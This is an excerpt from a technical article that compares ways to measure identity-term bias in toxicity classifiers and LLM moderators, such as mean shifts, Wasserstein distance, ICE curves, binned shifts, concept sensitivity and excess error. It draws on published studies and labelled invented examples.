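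Six levels with three meanings and eight wordings each would require 144 templates. For the 2,850 or so words that Ghosh and colleagues tested, that means about 410,000 scores instead of 94,000. If that is too many scores, testing fewer words is better than using one wording per level. Gan and colleagues simulated audits with 200 responses per model. The average error was 10.63 percentage points when all 200 responses used one template, and 1.86 when they were spread at random over 360 templates. Those templates also differed in task and tone, so wording accounts for only part of the improvement.

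### When the classifier changes

Even perfect templates would give unstable results if the classifier changed between tests, as Perspective API did repeatedly. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to study online discussion. Jigsaw retrained the model without keeping a public record of versions, so researchers could not request an old version or tell which version had produced a score.

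The best evidence of the effect of model version comes from Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings with published scores from 2020. By February 2023, the number of openings scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Only 232 had moved from non-toxic to toxic. They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public ranking that was about six months old. In the ranking by share of toxic output, 24 models changed place, and one rose from 35th to 23rd.

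Retraining can alter a response profile by lowering scores in general, which moves the baselines and changes labels. If every score fell by 0.8 in log-odds, a sentence at 0.60 would drop to 0.40. Retraining can also change how much particular words shift the score, especially when the developer is trying to remove a bias. Someone who compares a 2021 profile for "muslim" with a 2026 profile for "christian" therefore cannot tell whether a difference comes from the words or from retraining. Scoring both words and the baseline sentences on the same day avoids this problem.

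Perspective API will stop scoring text after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May 22 and August 28, 2026. Their archive includes HateCheck and 89,483 sentences made from the templates of Dixon and colleagues, so researchers will still be able to calculate mean shifts and profiles for the terms in those templates, but they will not be able to score new terms or paraphrases. The archive does not list Ghosh and colleagues' 33 templates, which people who already have access would need to rescore before the service closes.

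### What to store

Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording the date, threshold and, where available, version behind every score, and Pozzobon and colleagues recommend releasing the texts and scores as well. For a response profile, a complete record would contain:

- the exact text of every sentence, including punctuation, with its term, meaning, level and paraphrase number;
- every individual score, including the baselines, at full precision;
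- the classifier's name and version, or a copy of its weights, and all its settings;
- the date and time of each call;
- a fixed set of control sentences, with their scores from the beginning and end of the test.

The control sentences show whether the classifier changed during the test, which is a risk when scoring takes weeks. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring such a set whenever a new model is added to a ranking, and rescoring all the older models if the results have changed.

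When the classifier is a language model, the tester should also record the full instructions. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to their instructions, and Hy4 Preview then missed more hate against immigrants because the definition does not list immigration status. Its excess miss rate for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The tester should also ask each question several times and store every answer, since the model can answer the same question differently.

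Other people can use stored scores to check the calculations and draw the profile differently, but they need the classifier itself to test a new word or paraphrase. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers over closed services. OpenAI, for example, can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" in its moderation service, just as Perspective API's model changed.

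## Other measures that keep variation between sentences

A tester who has stored every score can summarise them in many ways besides a mean or a response profile. Some alternatives work on ordinary comments, and others work on models that return only a label. Each discards some information, and a few discard the same information as the mean.

### Separating groups and labels

Czarnowska and colleagues sort measures into three families: background measures, such as ScoreSens; multi-group measures, such as ScoreDev; and pairwise measures, which compare two groups at a time and average over the pairs.

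Many background measures also average over groups. Czarnowska and colleagues advise reporting each group separately, because pooling dilutes a difference that affects only a few groups. If a classifier adds 0.20 to the score for one religion and nothing for nine others, the average over all ten is 0.02. ScoreSens avoids this by giving each term its own result. Dixon and colleagues summed error gaps, which creates a different problem because the total tends to grow with each added group.

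Splitting the sentences by their true label can show where a bias lies. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier and found a clear difference for cisgender people on a measure of missed positive sentences but none on a measure of false positives, so the classifier treated the group differently only in positive sentences.

Scoring hateful and harmless sentences together can also make a poor classifier look even-handed. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four classifiers on 421 templates, each with a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The commercial product SiftNinja labelled between 23% and 28% of the sentences correctly for every group, but 96 of the templates are harmless, so a program that labelled everything harmless would get 22.8% right. Perspective API was correct about 80% of the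 time for every group, while a program that labelled everything hateful would get 77.2% right. Over the whole suite, SiftNinja caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases, and Perspective API correctly labelled only 48.2% of the harmless ones.

HateCheck also divides its 3,728 cases into 29 kinds, which Röttger and colleagues chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Although Perspective API was equally accurate across groups, its accuracy varied widely between kinds of sentence. It recognised every direct threat, but correctly labelled as non-hateful only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", 54.0% of positive statements about a group, such as "I love immigrants", and 84.1% of neutral ones.

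Czarnowska and colleagues' version of ScoreSens uses the probability of the correct label instead of the toxicity score. Suppose a term raises the toxicity score by 0.20 in every sentence, and half the sentences are toxic. The probability of the correct label rises by 0.20 in the toxic half and falls by 0.20 in the harmless half, so the mean is zero, and the tester has to split the sentences by true label to see the effect.

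The split still averages over all sentences that share a label, so an insult that scores 0.55 and a threat that scores 0.95 end up in the same mean.

### Comparing whole distributions

Some measures compare all the scores for two groups instead of their means. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. For two sets of n scores, the tester sorts each from lowest to highest, matches them in that order and averages the gaps:

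W₁ = (1/n) × Σ |a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎|

Here a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest scores in each set. Term D, from the invented examples used earlier, has a mean shift of zero because its increases and decreases cancel out. The distance picks it up:

| Rank | Baseline scores, sorted | Scores with term D, sorted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
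| 4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The distance has no sign, so it does not show whether a term raises or lowers scores. It also does not distinguish terms A, B and C, which act on different parts of the scale. If a term never lowers a score, its distance from the baseline equals its mean shift, which is 0.14 for all three.

Sorting also discards which score belongs to which sentence. Suppose a term raises a friendly remark from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers an insult from 0.8 to 0.2. The scores before and after are the same two numbers, so the distance is zero, although the classifier now misclassifies both sentences. For term D, the mean absolute shift within sentences is 0.18, but the distance is only 0.14.

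One of the measures that Czarnowska and colleagues review keeps scores linked to their sentence by calculating the distance within each sentence, which requires several terms per group. If three women's names score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 in a sentence, and three men's names score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, both means are 0.30 but the distance is 0.13. The tester then averages these distances over the sentences, so the result does not show where on the toxicity scale the groups differ.

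A significance test can't replace any of these measures, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. Czarnowska and colleagues found differences between nationalities in a three-label sentiment classifier with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The differences were almost certainly real, but they were small.

### One line for each sentence

Statisticians have often used partial dependence plots to explain complicated prediction models. These plots show how a model's average prediction changes as one input changes, but the average can be misleading. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate line for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. To draw one, the analyst holds the case's other inputs fixed, varies the input of interest and plots the predictions. The average of all the lines is the partial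 dependence plot.

Their example from medicine concerns 156 patients with depression who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. A model predicted each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 personal characteristics. The average line was flat, which suggested that the choice of treatment made no difference, but the lines for individual patients crossed. Switching treatment changed a patient's predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, and the model generally predicted milder symptoms with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

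In a perturbation test, each sentence is a case and the identity term is the input that varies, so each row in the table of scores becomes a line. A response profile plots these same curves one term at a time, using a column of the table and ordering the sentences by baseline score. Subtracting from each line its value at a chosen starting point gives what Goldstein and colleagues call a centred plot. If the starting point is the neutral word, the centred values are the shifts, and their average for a term is its ScoreSens.

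If the lines are parallel, each term adds the same amount in every sentence, so the mean is enough. The order of the terms depends on the sentence when the lines cross, as it did for the names in the 2019 study. Colouring the lines can help explain why they cross. Goldstein and colleagues coloured theirs by marital status, and a tester could colour them by each sentence's baseline score, length or subject.

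The medical model could only estimate how a patient would have responded to the treatment they did not receive. In a toxicity test, the score for an altered sentence is the classifier's actual output, though the sentence may be one that nobody would write. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each line at the value that occurred in the data, so that readers can see how much of the line is extrapolation. With natural sentences, the tester can mark the original word in the same way.

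Identity terms also have no natural order, so the slope of a line between "Muslim" and "Jewish" is meaningless. The graph becomes unreadable with many sentences, a weakness that *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising models, also points out. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the lines for a set of 5,000 wines. Their software can also group similar lines, much as k-means grouped response profiles.

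They also devised a visual test modelled on a police line-up. The analyst hides the real graph among 19 made from simulated data in which the input has the same effect in every case. If a viewer picks out the real one, the result is significant at the 0.05 level, because a random guess would be right one time in 20. A toxicity tester could use control phrases instead of simulations, hiding the graph for "a deaf person" among the graphs for 19 phrases such as "a left-handed person". This would test whether the classifier treats the identity term differently from harmless phrases of the same form, without the tester having to choose a single measure first.

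### Binning the shifts in natural comments

Ghosh and colleagues objected to both averaging and natural sentences, but a tester can accept either objection without the other. Venkit and colleagues used templates and still reported means. Prabhakaran and colleagues had already related shifts to baseline scores in natural comments, though only as one correlation for all the names together. They could have used the same data to graph this relationship for each name.

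Fryer and colleagues removed references to Islam from real comments in two ways. Perspective API's score fell by 0.15 on average when a language model rewrote the comments, and by 0.08 when they substituted Christian terms. They also published the distribution of the changes, which shows how many were large but not whether the large ones occurred in mild or hostile comments.

Economists use a graph for this purpose. They sort the data by one variable, divide it into bins and plot the mean of the other variable in each bin. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, worked out the statistical theory behind it. Most economists put equal numbers of cases in each bin, which works poorly for toxicity scores. If 80% of a site's comments score below 0.2, eight of ten bins will cover only scores below that. The following procedure adapts the graph by including more of the rarer, higher-scoring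 comments.

1. Take 10,000 random comments that contain "he" or "she", replace the pronoun with "someone" and score them.
2. Sort the comments into five bands by that score, and draw 200 at random from each band.
3. Score these 1,000 comments again with "a person" in the same place, and once more with the identity term. The shift is the identity-term score minus the "a person" score. The second neutral word avoids the distortion described earlier.
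4. In each band, calculate the mean shift m and the standard deviation s. The 95% interval is m ± 1.96 × s / √200.
5. Count the labels that the term adds and removes at the site's threshold.

The results for one term might look like this invented example:

| Baseline score | Share of the site's comments | Mean shift | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
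| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

Weighting each band by its share of the site's comments gives a ScoreSens of 0.08, so the tester loses nothing by keeping the bands.

The tester can also check how much of the pattern comes from the limits of the scale. A constant increase of 0.68 in log-odds would raise a score of 0.1 by 0.08, which matches the lowest band. But it would raise a score of 0.5 by 0.16 and a score of 0.7 by 0.12, both well above the intervals for those bands. The term therefore has less effect in hostile comments than the scale alone would predict.

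Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true mean, so the chance that at least one of the five misses is about 23%. Using 99% intervals reduces that to about 5%. Cattaneo and colleagues also provide bands that cover a whole curve at once and a method for choosing the number of bins, since too few hide the curve's shape and too many make it noisy. They criticise the common habit of always using 10 or 20 bins.

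They also warn that bin means conceal the spread within each bin. They constructed four data sets with very different spreads that produced identical graphs. In the lowest band above, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the term probably lowers many scores. Plotting the individual shifts would show this.

A band of 200 natural comments has 200 wordings, so one odd sentence cannot determine the profile's shape as it can when each level has only one template. But hostile comments also tend to be shorter than mild ones, and a single word may have more influence in a short text. To separate the effect of length from that of hostility, the tester needs to include both in one model. Cattaneo and colleagues show that a popular shortcut, which first removes the influence of the extra variable and then bins what is left, can badly distort a curved relationship. Templates control such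 differences better, so this part of the objection to natural sentences still applies when the tester stops averaging.

### How sentiment and identity combine

Ghosh and colleagues' templates contain no praise, but *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) covers positive sentiment as well as negative. It examines how a toxicity classifier's use of sentiment changes when a sentence names a group. The classifier is T_Unbiased, the Detoxify model that Venkit and colleagues also tested, whose developers had already tried to reduce its identity bias.

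They chose 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put them into sentences such as "Muslims are wonderful". They then used a technique called testing with concept activation vectors:

1. The classifier converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Averaging the representations of 50 random sentences with the same group and sentiment level gives a direction that stands for that combination.
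2. For each of 1,000 random tweets, the researchers calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the toxicity score.
3. The sensitivity is the share of tweets for which it would.
4. They repeat this with 100 different random selections and average the results.

The table gives the sensitivities for the toxicity label.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
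|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With "these people", the classifier behaves as one would hope. With "gay people" and "Black people", even strong praise wrongly raises the score for more than 90% of tweets.

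The classifier has the opposite fault with disabled people. It hardly responds to negative statements about them, so it may let abuse through. A tester who used only neutral sentences would measure zero sensitivity and conclude that the classifier treats the group well.

The sensitivity counts how often the score would rise but not by how much, so 0.93 could describe 930 tiny increases. It also averages over the 50 sentences that define the direction. Nejadgholi and colleagues showed the effect of this averaging by mixing very negative and very positive adjectives in "They are ___". Adding these sentences to random tweets raised the toxicity score by 0.11 on average, almost as much as adding moderately negative sentences did (0.12). Yet the sensitivity was 0.01 for the mixture and 0.47 for the negative sentences. They reasonably took this as evidence that the classifier had not learned the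 mixture as a single concept. But about half of the mixed sentences strongly raise the score, so a sensitivity near zero does not mean that every sentence is harmless.

The study used only one sentence pattern, and the technique requires access to the classifier's internal layers, which rules out commercial services. The same restriction applies to two other methods that keep information about individual texts:

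- Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, calculate how steeply a model's output changes as the numbers representing gendered words change. This gives each text its own value, which agreed with people's judgements of bias better than an existing substitution measure did. The calculation ignores the direction of the change, so it cannot separate wrongful removals from missed abuse.
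- Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, then group comments with similar patterns. Among 487 Wikipedia comments that mentioned "gay", they found a group of non-toxic ones in which words such as "LGBT" and "homosexual" also had a strong influence. This can reveal contexts that a tester would not have thought of, but without a substitution it does not measure what the word "gay" does to the score.

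### Models that return only labels

Many language models return a label without a toxicity score, so a tester cannot draw a profile of their scores. Wang and Song compared groups on the 421 HateCheck templates instead. For each group g, they calculated the excess error:

Δ_g = mean over t in T of [e_tg − mean over h ≠ g of e_th]

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels template t for group g and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and the same sentence about only one of the other six groups, that template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, to the figure for women. Wang and Song calculated the excess separately for hateful and harmless templates, the split by true label that Czarnowska and colleagues recommend.

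Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the same sentences about other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain either. A classifier in the original HateCheck study had the same weakness, labelling only 34.9% of sentences about women correctly and at least 69% of those about every other group.

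On the harmless templates, little difference between groups remained. GLM-5.3-Flash's excess for Black people was three or four templates out of 96, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. The comparison therefore rules out a very large gap but not a moderate one.

Excess error is again a mean over templates, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model misses one sentence only when it is about women, and another only when it is about any of the other six groups. The first contributes 1 and the second −1, so the excess for women is zero. Wang and Song also report the share of templates in which the label depends on the group. Opposite errors don't cancel in this measure, which would be 100% in the example.

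Wang and Song also break down the misses by type of sentence. Hy4 Preview's 32 misses for women were spread over 13 of HateCheck's categories. Eight were open expressions of strong dislike, and nine were sentences with altered spelling. A single odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, but the misses are not 32 independent pieces of evidence, because Hy4 Preview tended to make the same error on a sentence and its misspelled version (a correlation of 0.55). Wang and Song resampled individual templates as if they were unrelated, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Resampling each sentence together with its variants would correct this.

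Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. In 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 Preview missed for women but got right for another group, it described the sentence about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for another group. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and Wang and Song identified the reasons by matching set phrases. Still, the pattern suggests testing whether the gap persists in sentences that cannot refer to one person. Giving the model a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the excess only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

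If a service reveals the probability of each answer, the per-sample measures that Yang and colleagues used can also detect changes too small to alter a label. Prompting the model to rate its own confidence may not help. When Wang and Song did this, MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | What it keeps | What it discards | What it requires |
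|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift (ScoreSens) | Direction and average size of each term's effect | Which sentences the term affects | Scores |
| Means by true label | Differences between toxic and harmless sentences | Variation among sentences with the same label | Scores and labelled sentences |
| Wasserstein-1 over all sentences | Changes in the spread of scores, including some that cancel in the mean | Direction, and which score belongs to which sentence | Scores |
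| Wasserstein-1 within each sentence | Differences between groups in the same sentence | Direction, and position on the scale once averaged | Scores for several terms per group |
| Individual conditional expectation curves | Every score, and changes in the order of terms | Nothing, but many lines are unreadable | Scores |
| Response profile | Every score for a term, in order of baseline | Nothing, but one template per level confuses wording with level | Scores and templates |
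| Binned shifts | Average effect at each baseline level in real comments | Spread within a bin, unless plotted | Scores for thousands of comments |
| Concept sensitivity | How identity changes the use of sentiment | Size of the effect, and differences between the sentences that define a concept | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Accumulated prediction sensitivity | A separate value for each text | Direction of the effect | Access to the model's internal layers |
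| Clusters of word influence | The contexts in which a word matters | The effect of replacing the word | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Excess error | Differences between groups on identical sentences | Changes that do not alter a label, and opposite errors that cancel | Labelled templates for every group |
| Share of templates with differing labels | How often the group changes the label | Which group the model treats worse | Templates for every group |
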